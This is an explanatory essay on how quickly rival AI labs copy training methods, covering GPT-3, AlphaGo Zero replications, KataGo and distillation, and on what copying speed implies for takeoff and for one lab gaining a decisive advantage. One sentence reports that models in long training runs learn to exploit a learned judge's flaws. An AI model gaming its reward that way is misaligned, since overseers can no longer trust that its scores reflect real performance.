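# How quickly rival AI labs copy new training methods, and what that implies for takeoff speed

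## What is being copied, and why does the speed of copying matter for takeoff?

A training method is the procedure that turns data and computing power into a capable AI model, as distinct from the model itself. Frontier labs, the developers whose best models are at or near the highest capability yet reached, compete to find better methods. When one lab finds a better method, others usually get it working within months. A follower is a developer trying to match what a frontier lab has already done, and a company can lead in one method and follow in another.

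The speed of this copying matters for takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Many developers go through that period together if followers keep up, but if they fall behind, one developer could go through it alone and end up with abilities that nobody else can match or check. How fast capabilities rise is different from how long one developer holds them alone, but evidence about one can easily be mistaken for evidence about the other.

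### How a frontier model is made

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections are the model's weights, and training adjusts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into stages. Pretraining uses the most computing power. In this stage, the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound and gradually learns the patterns in them. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge.

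Post-training then shapes the base model for particular kinds of work. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises bad ones. In mathematics and coding, the reward can come from a verifier, a program or model that checks whether a proposed answer is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual kinds, including proof checkers for formal mathematics, unit tests for code, and win or loss for games.

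The Chinese company DeepSeek has given an unusually full public account of how this works. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training run in which the model wrote 16 separate answers to each question and earned a reward for every answer that a simple rule could confirm. In mathematics the rule compared the final answer with the known solution; for programming problems, the software ran the code against test cases. (The model earned a further reward for laying out its answer in the required format.) What counted in the end was how each answer did against the rest of its group:

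advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the other 12 are wrong and score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, so useful questions are near the limit of what the model can already do.

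This model's training included no worked examples of reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, it began to write longer and longer workings, check them, and try other approaches when one failed. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Models that write out such workings before they answer are called reasoning models.

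The approach is only as good as its verifier. DeepSeek declined to use a learned model to judge reasoning tasks, because models in long training runs learn to exploit such a judge's flaws. Even a test suite will pass some code with errors it doesn't test for. Open-ended work such as writing has no answer key, so developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a language model marks one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics extend the method beyond mathematics and code but make it depend heavily on the model that does the marking.

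Self-play needs no question bank. The system trains by competing against copies of itself in games or other tasks, so its opponent improves whenever it does. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from the London lab DeepMind, learned the board game Go this way, starting from little more than the rules, with the result of each game as the reward.

Verifier-driven search means generating many candidate answers, scoring them with a verifier, and building on or training on the best. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), language models propose computer programs, automated evaluators run and score them, and a database stores the results for use in the next round of proposals. The system found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, improving on a method from 1969. It also sped up part of the code used to train Gemini, the model family it runs on, which cut Gemini's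 training time by 1%.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek trained several much smaller models on worked solutions from its large R1 model, and they outperformed the ordinary versions of the same models.

### What can spread

The least a lab can learn from a rival is that something works, and sometimes that is all it was missing. Ben Cottier studied the spread of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI published in May 2020, in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. He concluded that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build such a model, but had not grasped how useful it would be or how predictably language models improve with size. Once GPT-3 had made this clear, they built their own.

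Knowing the details of a method also helps a lab copy it. Cottier estimates that publishing all the settings of a training run saves a lab trying to replicate it about 8% of the computing cost. A deeper finding can save far more. DeepMind's 2022 work on balancing a model's size against the amount of training data cut the computation needed for a given performance roughly threefold. Researchers express such gains as effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. A lab that adopted DeepMind's finding roughly tripled its effective compute without adding chips.

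Access to code and data mostly saves followers time, and it saves weaker followers more. The lack of open-source training code delayed EleutherAI, an independent research collective, by about two months when it tried to build a GPT-3-like model. It delayed Meta, which had more staff and money, by about two weeks.

Anyone who can use a model can get its outputs, which can be used to train another model, a process called distillation. If the model is open-weight, anyone can also download its learned parameters, or weights. People with the hardware to run it then have its capabilities immediately, but they don't learn from the weights how to train a better model.

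### The routes

Cottier distinguishes four routes by which these things reach other developers:

- Open publication: the original developers release the model, code, data or method, or permit someone else to.
- Replication: another group trains a model of identical architecture from scratch and comes within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks.
- Incremental research: a group makes a fairly small change to an existing method and gets something comparable or better.
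- Multiple discovery: two groups reach the same result independently, without copying.

Until May 2022, most developers that got a GPT-3-like model did so through incremental research, building something a little different from GPT-3 rather than trying to clone it. Multiple discovery, in which developers reach the same result independently, can be hard to distinguish from copying from the outside, and it limits what secrecy can achieve. Cottier doubts that it played much part in this case, but guesses that if OpenAI had published nothing, another developer would have found either a model as capable as GPT-3 or the scaling laws behind it in about six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months.

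Cottier set aside leaks and espionage, which did not seem to have mattered by 2022. A current list should include theft and two other routes. A model's weights are a file, so anyone who copies the file has the model. Staff movement is harder to trace. People who change employers take what they remember with them, including which experiments failed, which papers seldom record. Cottier estimated that the core team for a GPT-3-like model needed at least two years of collective experience in training large language models, which a few well-chosen hires could supply.

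A lab can use distillation to copy from a rival by training on the outputs of the rival's models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic competes with all three labs and cites the episode in support of export controls on chips. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much the labs gained.

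### Two kinds of lag

Method lag is the time from a method's first use or announcement until an independent group makes it work. Capability lag is the time from when one lab's model reaches a given capability level until a follower's model reaches the same level, by any method.

GPT-3 shows how much the method lag and the capability lag can differ. By December 2020, DeepMind had trained Gopher, a better model built on the same principle, which puts the method lag at about seven months from OpenAI's publication. Meta completed the first successful deliberate replica, OPT-175B, in May 2022, and it barely met Cottier's 2% threshold. Meta's capability lag was therefore 23 months, even though OpenAI had described the method publicly from the start. Cottier attributes the slow spread mainly to the cost of computing power and the shortage of people who could run such a project. The delay made the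 copy cheaper, with Meta's final training run costing an estimated $1.7 million against OpenAI's $12 million, partly because newer chips were several times more efficient.

Distillation can reverse the order, letting a follower gain a capability before it learns the method behind it. By training on a stronger model's outputs, the follower may match that model on some tasks without knowing how its developers achieved that performance.

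Either figure also depends on which dates mark the start and end of the gap. DeepMind did not publish Gopher until December 2021, so an outsider would have counted 19 months instead of seven. Cottier estimates that OpenAI had held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months, which would make the real gap between the two labs about 11 months. Systems that a company uses only internally are even harder to date, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* specifically identifies them as a gap in public knowledge.

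### Speed, continuity and locality

Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) collects more than ten accounts of what takeoff means, many of which are about different questions.

Some definitions of takeoff are about speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from roughly human-level AI to strong superintelligence: minutes to days is fast, months or years is moderate, and decades or centuries is slow. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff involves growth of about 19% a year.

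A takeoff is discontinuous if it contains a jump far above the previous trend, so a fast but smooth rise does not qualify. The researcher Katja Grace measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same improvement.

A takeoff is local if one project pulls far ahead of all others. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have long disagreed about this possibility.

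These properties can occur in almost any combination. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, points out that a fast takeoff can follow a predictable trend and a slow one can contain surprises. If all the major labs stayed level and their models doubled in ability each month, the takeoff would be fast and could be continuous, but it would not be local. If one lab made a discovery worth ten years of ordinary progress and kept it secret for decades while AI otherwise advanced slowly, the takeoff would be local and discontinuous, but slow. The properties still influence one another. CeSIA expects speed to favour a single leader, because rivals have less time to catch up.

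Many writers say "slow" takeoff when they mean "smooth" takeoff. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that a smooth takeoff may well be faster in calendar time. AI contributes to AI research throughout a smooth takeoff, whereas in a sharp one developers use it that way only towards the end.

### Why short lags do not settle the matter

Quick copying could make takeoff both faster and less concentrated in one lab. The leading lab also benefits from copying, because no lab makes every useful discovery first. Cottier argues that knowledge from other developers can help the leader reach very powerful AI sooner.

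Short lags seem to be strong evidence against a local takeoff, in which one project pulls away from the rest, because a leader has little chance to build an advantage if every improvement reaches its rivals within months. Daniel Kokotajlo disputes a version of this view in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). In that version, growth will be continuous and spread across many projects, and trade and theft will carry technology between them, so nobody will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.

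Kokotajlo answers that a lead of fixed length matters more when technology advances faster. If it advances 10 times faster during takeoff, a 3-year lead contains as much progress as a 30-year lead did before, and if it advances 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 years does. Kokotajlo thinks leads of about 30 years have given nations such an advantage in the past. The leader can protect its position by hoarding innovations, but the argument fails if leaks also speed up tenfold or more.

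A lab that takes six months to copy a rival's advances is six months of progress behind at today's pace. If research ran ten times faster and copying still took six months, the lab would be behind by the equivalent of five years of progress at today's pace. To keep the gap at its original size, it would have to copy each advance in about 18 days.

Some kinds of copying could plausibly become ten times faster. News that a method works can spread through the industry in a day, and a follower can start collecting a new model's outputs as soon as it gets access. Meta took 23 months for other reasons. Faster research doesn't guarantee that a follower short of chips will get them ten times sooner.

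## Why do theorists disagree about whether one project could pull far ahead?

Theorists were arguing about whether followers could keep up with a runaway leader before today's language models existed. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question in a series of blog posts in late 2008, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself until it is far more intelligent than anything else. Yudkowsky expected this to take weeks or hours and to happen inside one system. Hanson also thought that machine intelligence would make the economy grow much faster, but he expected AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy to advance together. They disagreed largely about where improvements come from and how easily they spread.

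### Many small improvements

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools unusually good at improving one another. The company keeps its main improvements to itself, uses each generation of tools to build the next, and plans to stay closed until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

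The nearest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who saw in 1962 that computers could become tools for making better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. The team had a long head start with one of the century's most powerful inventions but displaced almost nobody. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had been able to visit the future and see modern software. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small insights usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

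Robin Hanson calls innovation "lumpy" when a few big advances account for much of the gain. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he reads the research as showing that innovation is mostly many small advances, with an occasional bigger one. He accepts that single products can be an exception, because a firm can do well with a small team working in secret, and one invention can make a big difference to what it sells. A nation's output combines the work of a great many such teams, so single inventions matter much less to it, and a nation that stopped sharing ideas with others would mostly hurt itself. A program that plays Go is narrow in scope, like a product, but a system that could do nearly all the mental work in an economy would be closer in scope to a nation. Hanson therefore expects many teams in many firms to contribute to such a system, and none to get very far ahead.

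Copying is central to this argument. During the 2008 debate, Hanson listed 15 factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The gap grows if competitors have very unequal resources, if winning once makes it easier to win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks if firms need each other's inputs, share standards, or can find out what their rivals are doing. Farming and industry left much smaller gaps between winners and losers than the earliest life on Earth, which seems to have wiped out every competing form. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had started to leak more easily.

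In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson also names observations that would change his mind, including two big lumps of progress in a row and unusually uneven citations in machine learning. If a handful of papers collected a far larger share of citations than in other fields, that would suggest a few big ideas accounted for most of the progress. Citations are a poor test of whether one lab could pull far ahead, though, because nobody cites a breakthrough that a lab keeps secret.

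Hanson (2023), in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears*, describes one project pulling far ahead as a coincidence of three rare things: a very lumpy advance (one that comes in a single large step), a technology that improves abilities broadly, and a powerful technology that one project keeps secret for a long time. If these were independent, the combination would be very rare. But they may not be independent, because, as one reader objected, an AI that could improve itself might supply the first two together.

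### Self-improvement inside one project

Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson's factors but thought the list was missing the most important mechanism, recursivity, which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. He thought this and cumulative advantage explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Better software helps a programmer without changing the programmer's brain, but an AI that redesigns itself changes the designer, and it can do so without waiting for a community of users. Hanson replied that he couldn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

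Yudkowsky also found it hard to imagine any two general AI projects exchanging what they had learned, because in 2008 each had its own design. He thought an AI could modify its own code far more easily than it could sell the modification to an AI with different code. If projects stayed this different, each one's improvements would compound within that project without spreading to others. Hanson thought the variety was a sign of a young technology, as when steam-powered cars competed with other kinds. He expected designs to converge as AI developers discovered what worked, which would make sharing easier.

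On this point, the evidence so far favours Hanson. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews the roughly 700-page debate and scores the predictions that later evidence can settle. AI has converged on neural networks, and largely on one design, the transformer. An improvement to transformers helps with speech, text and images alike. Researchers can also average the weights of two models that share a design and training data, and get a working mixture of both. Yudkowsky scored better on other questions. Hanson had thought well of Cyc, a hand-built database of facts about the world, and had considered computer emulations of human brains slightly more likely than hand-coded AI to be the first machine intelligence.

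The same review faults Yudkowsky for expecting algorithms to matter much more than computing power. He had guessed that a mind about as clever as a human's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or possibly one from 1996. Because computing power is important, a small group working from a basement is unlikely to take over. But a large company with more chips than its rivals could stay ahead even if they knew all its methods.

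The past decade is also a limited test of Yudkowsky's prediction, which was about AIs in the middle of rebuilding themselves. The easy sharing of methods in that time took place between human researchers, who worked at human speed and mostly wanted others to use their work.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. While the match was still under way, Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, argued that AlphaGo's success supported the view that one project could pull far ahead. As far as he knew, DeepMind had not worked with any of the companies that sold Go programs, and had used very few of the refinements in the best open-source ones. It kept one widely known technique, Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many possible continuations, and built most of the rest from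 scratch.

Hanson had once said that AI components weren't traded because the AIs of the time were terrible, and that trade would come as they improved. Yudkowsky pointed out that AI had improved and DeepMind still hadn't needed to buy any components. He also noted that DeepMind had jumped ahead of everyone else even though it had published how it built an earlier version of the program.

AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017. It used one neural network where its predecessor had two, and passed human level after three days of self-play. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky emphasized that DeepMind had discarded the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries, and the program got stronger without it. Hanson had expected such accumulated knowledge to be a barrier to rapid progress across many fields, since a newcomer would have to acquire it piece by piece from others.

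Yudkowsky thought that if nobody else could immediately build AlphaGo Zero, there were two likely reasons. Google had its own AI chips, called tensor processing units, which were not generally available, and DeepMind had a "silo of expertise" in making existing ideas work. Neither advantage is a secret method, and the two could last for very different lengths of time, because rivals can eventually buy or design comparable chips, while expertise tends to move with the people who have it. Yudkowsky did not estimate how long either would last. Other groups later rebuilt the system.

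Simplicity also creates a problem for his argument. Simpler, more general methods depend less on a large body of shared knowledge, so rivals should be able to reproduce them more easily once the idea is known. AlphaGo Zero's simplicity is good evidence that a single team can make a big jump, but not that the team can keep the result to itself.

Hanson answered that one more simple tool was very little evidence about whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. Computers have long sorted lists and fit lines to data at superhuman levels, and nobody takes this as a sign of approaching general intelligence. He argued that most real problems need complicated combinations of simple tools, and that the hard part is managing the complexity. Success at one board game, even at champion level, might therefore be little evidence of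 such broad ability. Hanson wanted to know how complex the strongest broad systems were.

By that standard, later language models challenge Hanson's view more than AlphaGo Zero did. They handle many kinds of tasks with one basic design, and by 2021 Yudkowsky considered GPT-3's generality a refutation of Hanson. But Hanson had predicted convergence on one design, and that convergence has helped methods spread.

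In a later discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano tried to measure how unusual the Go programs were. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. DeepMind's strongest version stood about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That gain would have taken 16 years at the old rate but took about five, which put DeepMind about 11 years ahead of the trend. Extra hardware accounted for at least two of those years, and testing programs against versions of themselves exaggerates the differences between strong ones. Christiano first estimated that DeepMind was five years ahead of the trend, then settled on about ten.

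That is a large jump. Christiano thought it happened because hardly anyone had been spending money on Go. Progress had depended largely on individual programmers until a big laboratory started working on the game.

### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano (2018) had already made the general version of this argument in *Takeoff speeds*. For most things that people want to build, a slightly worse version is easier to build, so if many people are trying, somebody will probably build the worse version first. An AI slightly short of "incredibly intelligent" would still transform the economy and give its owners great military power. The first incredibly intelligent AI would therefore arrive in a world that weaker AIs had already changed.

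Financial incentives make it more likely that a weaker but still transformative AI will be built before one that could take over the world. If an investor would pay a large sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it would almost certainly have been worth paying half as much six months earlier for one that could only transform it, and collecting enormous profits in the meantime. The same reasoning applies to military power, because a rival could spend less to get a weaker system sooner and use its advantage before the decisive system was ready.

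The human species is the obvious counterexample. Humans and chimpanzees are closely related, but only humans have built nuclear power plants. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technological ability, so a small change could still produce large gains in it. AI developers, he argues, are trying to make their systems useful, so they would quickly make such gains.

Christiano's argument depends much less on copying than Hanson's does, because rivals attracted by the same rewards can stay level by making the same discoveries independently. In a later discussion with Ngo and colleagues, he bases this on two generalisations, that valuable technology usually takes a lot of work and that larger rewards usually attract more people to do it. He considers the second slightly less reliable.

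Even if someone always builds a slightly worse version first, one company could still pull ahead by building that version every time. It could reinvest the profits from each model in more chips and lengthen its lead steadily, with no sudden jump. The argument rules out a local takeoff only if the earlier systems belong to different owners or spread to them.

Christiano described evidence that would count against his own view. He told Yudkowsky in 2021 that he would be surprised if a sum spent on research produced something worth far more than the sum, except in cases selected because they turned out well. He also said he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if AI research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year, because a newcomer's money could then buy a big lead over everything before it. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky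 Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### Thresholds

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky's main objection to Christiano's essay was that a forerunner with 95% of a later system's technology need not have 95% of its effect, or even 10%. He pointed out that AlphaGo added only a little to existing AI techniques but broke the trend in Go, and that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

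He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows or dies out depending on its multiplication factor, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. After 10,000 generations, a reaction with a factor of 0.999 shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size, while one with a factor of 1.001 grows to about 22,000 times its original size. Similarly, an AI whose improvements each led to slightly less than one further improvement, on average, would run out of them. A very similar AI just above that threshold would not, so a follower could copy nearly everything the leader had done and still stall.

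Christiano thinks the approach to the line would be slow and visible. He imagines measuring how long each AI would need to reach superintelligence unaided. That time might halve every year, so a system that needed two years would come long before one that needed two hours (about 13 years before, if the rate stayed constant). Yudkowsky doubts that such a trend exists. He thinks GPT-3 would never reach superintelligence, however long it ran. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who took part in the discussion, suggested that both men expect the time needed to drop at some point from infinite to finite. Yudkowsky expects it to be fairly short at that point, while Christiano expects it to be long and then to keep falling.

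They also disagree about which past inventions are good comparisons. Christiano draws on semiconductors, aeroplanes and other large industries, where many people have already taken the easy gains. He thinks a project that is behind can leap forward by learning a trick that others know, but a project at the front rarely can. Yudkowsky replies that people who like smooth graphs can always find an industry with a smooth graph. He accepts that new technology often takes a lot of work, but says Christiano must also assume that the decisive system will cost something like $100 billion, that several parties will spend $10 billion first, and that the $10 billion will already buy much of the benefit. He says that 20 or 200 people are sometimes enough, and that core research teams often work badly above about 50.

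Christiano's view has some historical support. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds that large jumps in technology have been rare, although it treats a technology's first appearance separately from jumps in existing technologies. Theorists disagree about how much this should count for AI. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argued that the effects of the first general AI depend on how general intelligence works, and that we can learn little about that from a list of steam engines and telescopes. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, saw no particular reason to treat AI as an exception and started from a probability of about 5% for a large jump.

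Yudkowsky's view is the hardest of the three to test before takeoff. Christiano complained that it predicted strange things at the end and nothing unusual beforehand. Yudkowsky's clearest commitment to him was that an AI industry with investment and revenue in the trillions before any takeoff sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. A long period in which AI gradually sped up AI research in several labs at once would also count against Yudkowsky's view.

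### Do leaks rule out a local takeoff?

Of the three positions, Hanson's is closest to the view that leaks rule out a local takeoff, but even he treats them as one factor among many.

A lasting lead is evidence that methods spread slowly only if followers lack the method itself, rather than chips or engineers. But DeepMind kept its lead in Go after publishing its method, and OpenAI kept its lead over Meta after publishing the GPT-3 paper.

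Copying also has to be quick compared with takeoff to keep one project from pulling far ahead, as Kokotajlo's argument about fixed leads implies. Followers with a six-month lag might keep up during the years-long acceleration that Christiano describes, but not in a takeoff of a few weeks. So anyone who argues that leaks would prevent a local takeoff has to assume that takeoff will be fairly slow, which Yudkowsky denies.

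Partial leaks are harder to judge. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* considers a leading project that makes 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public sources. As general progress speeds up, the project's lead grows slightly when measured in ideas but shrinks dramatically when measured in months. Such a lead would probably be harmless if each idea added a little to what an AI could do. But if there is a threshold of the kind Yudkowsky describes, a few private ideas might be enough for the project to cross it first.

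Even if labs copied each other slowly, one project might not pull far ahead. Several well-funded labs could stay level without learning from each other, as Christiano expects, or the leader could depend on suppliers that also serve its rivals.

Labs could also leak less just when leaks mattered most. Yudkowsky observed in 2016 that DeepMind had published its methods for Go when the world wasn't at stake. In 2008 he had argued that competitors share more when they have similar values and expect gradual rewards, and less when they are racing to reach a prize first. A lab that believed its next system would be decisive would have a much stronger reason to keep its methods secret than DeepMind had with Go.

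## How long did earlier breakthroughs take to copy?

A follower can be slow to copy a method because it doesn't know how the method works, lacks the computing power to use it, or never thought it worth trying. The histories of Go programs, protein structure prediction and GPT-3 include enough dates and budgets to separate these causes, at least roughly. The Go programs are the easiest to trace because many of the people who copied them worked in public.

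### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero on 18 October 2017. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a training loop with four steps:

1. A neural network takes in the current position and the last few before it. It gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Its weights are random at the start, so both outputs are worthless.
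2. A tree search uses the network to look ahead. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows a line of play until it reaches a position that is new to the search. The network evaluates that position, and the program updates its running averages for the moves that led there.
3. The program plays both sides of a complete game, choosing every move this way. It stores the search's move probabilities for each position and, when the game ends, adds the winner.
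4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to those from the search and its estimates come closer to the real results. The updated network then guides the next round of games.

During the search, each simulation follows the move with the highest score:

score = average result so far + c × network's probability × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

Suppose a position has had 100 visits and the constant c is 1.5. Move A has 60 of the visits, an average result of 0.50 and a network probability of 0.4, so it scores 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60. Move B has only 10 visits, an average result of 0.45 and a probability of 0.2, so it scores 0.45 + 0.27 = 0.72. The next simulation tries B, although A has the better average result so far. After the search, the moves with the most visits are usually much stronger than the network's first choices.

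Training then minimises an error with two main parts (plus a small penalty on large weights):

error = (actual result − predicted result)² − sum over moves of [search probability × log(network probability)]

The network therefore always has a somewhat better player to imitate, which is itself with a search added. The search improves as the network does. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games.

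*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero. AlphaZero also dropped the requirement that each new network win 55% of 400 test games before replacing the old one.

### Why followers rebuilt Zero but not the original AlphaGo

DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero nineteen months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It had already published the design of an earlier AlphaGo, but Tanksley and Wunsch (2019), in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*, found that attempts to replicate it "really went nowhere". They blame the difficulty outsiders had in getting enough training data. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which needed only the rules of Go, the first AlphaGo learned from hundreds of thousands of games between strong human players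 before it began playing itself.

Data can't be the whole explanation, since several groups had trained Go networks on human games before AlphaGo appeared. The original AlphaGo was also harder to build than AlphaGo Zero. It had one network to choose moves, another to judge positions, a separate fast program that played random games to the end, and some hand-designed inputs. Each part took its own work and could fail separately. AlphaGo Zero used a simpler search and a single network that took only the stones as input.

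Self-play also made it easier to share the work, because a thousand strangers can each leave a computer playing Go overnight. Assembling a good collection of professional games would be hard to divide among them.

Tanksley and Wunsch's conclusion is most reliable for open projects, because outsiders know much less about when the proprietary Go programs from Tencent and other companies reached a given strength.

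### Rebuilding AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind released neither the code nor the trained network, and its papers left out several settings. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) lists the gaps a Facebook team had to fill when it rebuilt the system. The team tried several values for the missing exploration constant, c, and settled on 1.5. It also had to choose a "virtual loss", which stops parallel searches from crowding onto the same move. With a tenth of the chosen value, the program won only 22% of its games against the standard version. For AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind didn't disclose how much hardware had generated the self-play games, so other labs couldn't properly estimate how much they would need.

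These gaps did little to delay a first attempt. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who had written an earlier Go program called Leela, rebuilt the full network two days after the announcement. The harder problem was computing power. In *Zero performance*, a message to a mailing list for Go programmers, Pascutto (2017) calculated that a good consumer graphics card would need about 9.3 seconds per self-play move, compared with DeepMind's 0.4. At roughly 200 moves a game, one card would take about 1,700 years to play 29 million games. Pascutto thought a volunteer effort might attract 10 people, or 80 with luck, so the games would still take 20 to 170 years. He asked the list to find a mistake in his calculation.

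Nobody found one, but people did find ways to reduce the work. A smaller network with a shorter search would cut the computation about 32-fold, and the project could keep its games if it later moved to a larger network. The resulting project, Leela Zero, used volunteers' computers to play games and send them to a central server. It still took more than a year to reach the top level, according to Jane Street's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. Bugs slowed roughly the first 10–15% of the run.

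Chess followed a similar pattern. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* records that Gary Linscott, a co-author of the leading chess program Stockfish, adapted Leela Zero's code to chess. Tanksley and Wunsch date the release of the chess version to late 2017, within weeks of DeepMind's chess paper. The program beat its first human grandmaster in April 2018, and in February 2019 it won a cup for chess programs, playing about as well as the best conventional ones. DeepMind's program had trained for nine hours on thousands of the company's specialized chips. The volunteers took about 14 months to reach a roughly comparable level, and they had working code for nearly all of that time.

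Facebook had far more hardware. Its program, ELF OpenGo, beat four of the world's top 30 players by 20 games to 0. Tian's *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF* dates the release of the code and trained model to 2 May 2018, six and a half months after DeepMind's announcement. The model that won those games was a prototype that nobody could have reproduced exactly, because the team had changed the code during training. A later, clean run used 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips most AI developers train on) for about 16 days and reached superhuman strength after nine.

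Tencent released an open-source program, PhoenixGo, in 2018, and Tian and colleagues judged it about as strong as Leela Zero. *Minigo* describes another reconstruction, which matched Leela Zero after ten days on 800 of Google's chips. These groups had different resources and partly different aims, but all got the method to work. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (Cazenave, 2020) recounts that programmers had by then applied it to games as varied as Hex, draughts and Othello. One of them, Rémi Coulom, had reached superhuman strength at Go on limited hardware.

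Of the well-documented copies, KataGo used the least computing power. David Wu started it as a personal project and later got computing power from his employer, the trading firm Jane Street. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) reports that KataGo passed ELF OpenGo's final model after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. KataGo used about 1.4 GPU-years, while ELF OpenGo used roughly 74, about 50 times as much. Wu estimates that Leela Zero used about 10 times as much computing as KataGo, based on a rough count of the network calculations in each program's self-play.

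To find out where the savings came from, Wu removed one technique at a time in runs of about two days and measured how much longer the program took to reach the same strength.

| Technique | What it does | Training time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed search lengths | Searches most moves quickly and a minority thoroughly, giving more finished games per day | 1.37 times as long |
| Forced exploration with pruning | Makes the search try unlikely moves, then removes the bad ones from the training data | 1.25 times |
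| Global pooling | Lets the network take the whole board into account at once | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | Gives the network an extra lesson from each position | 1.30 times |
| Predicting territory and score | Tells the network which part of the board it misjudged | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | Point out features such as stones in danger of capture | 1.55 times |

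Multiplied together, these come to about 9 times. Wu thinks that is too low, because several techniques were still growing in value when the short runs ended, and attributes some of the remaining difference to infrastructure. Each of the six is a fairly small idea, and the first four aren't specific to Go, so DeepMind could have used them. A follower that starts late with little hardware has a strong reason to look for such savings. Wu also published the code.

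### AlphaFold 2

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and biologists have long tried to predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids. Every two years, researchers test their prediction methods in a blind assessment called CASP. At CASP14, in late 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did far better than every other entry. DeepMind outlined the method at the conference but did not publish it in full until 15 July 2021.

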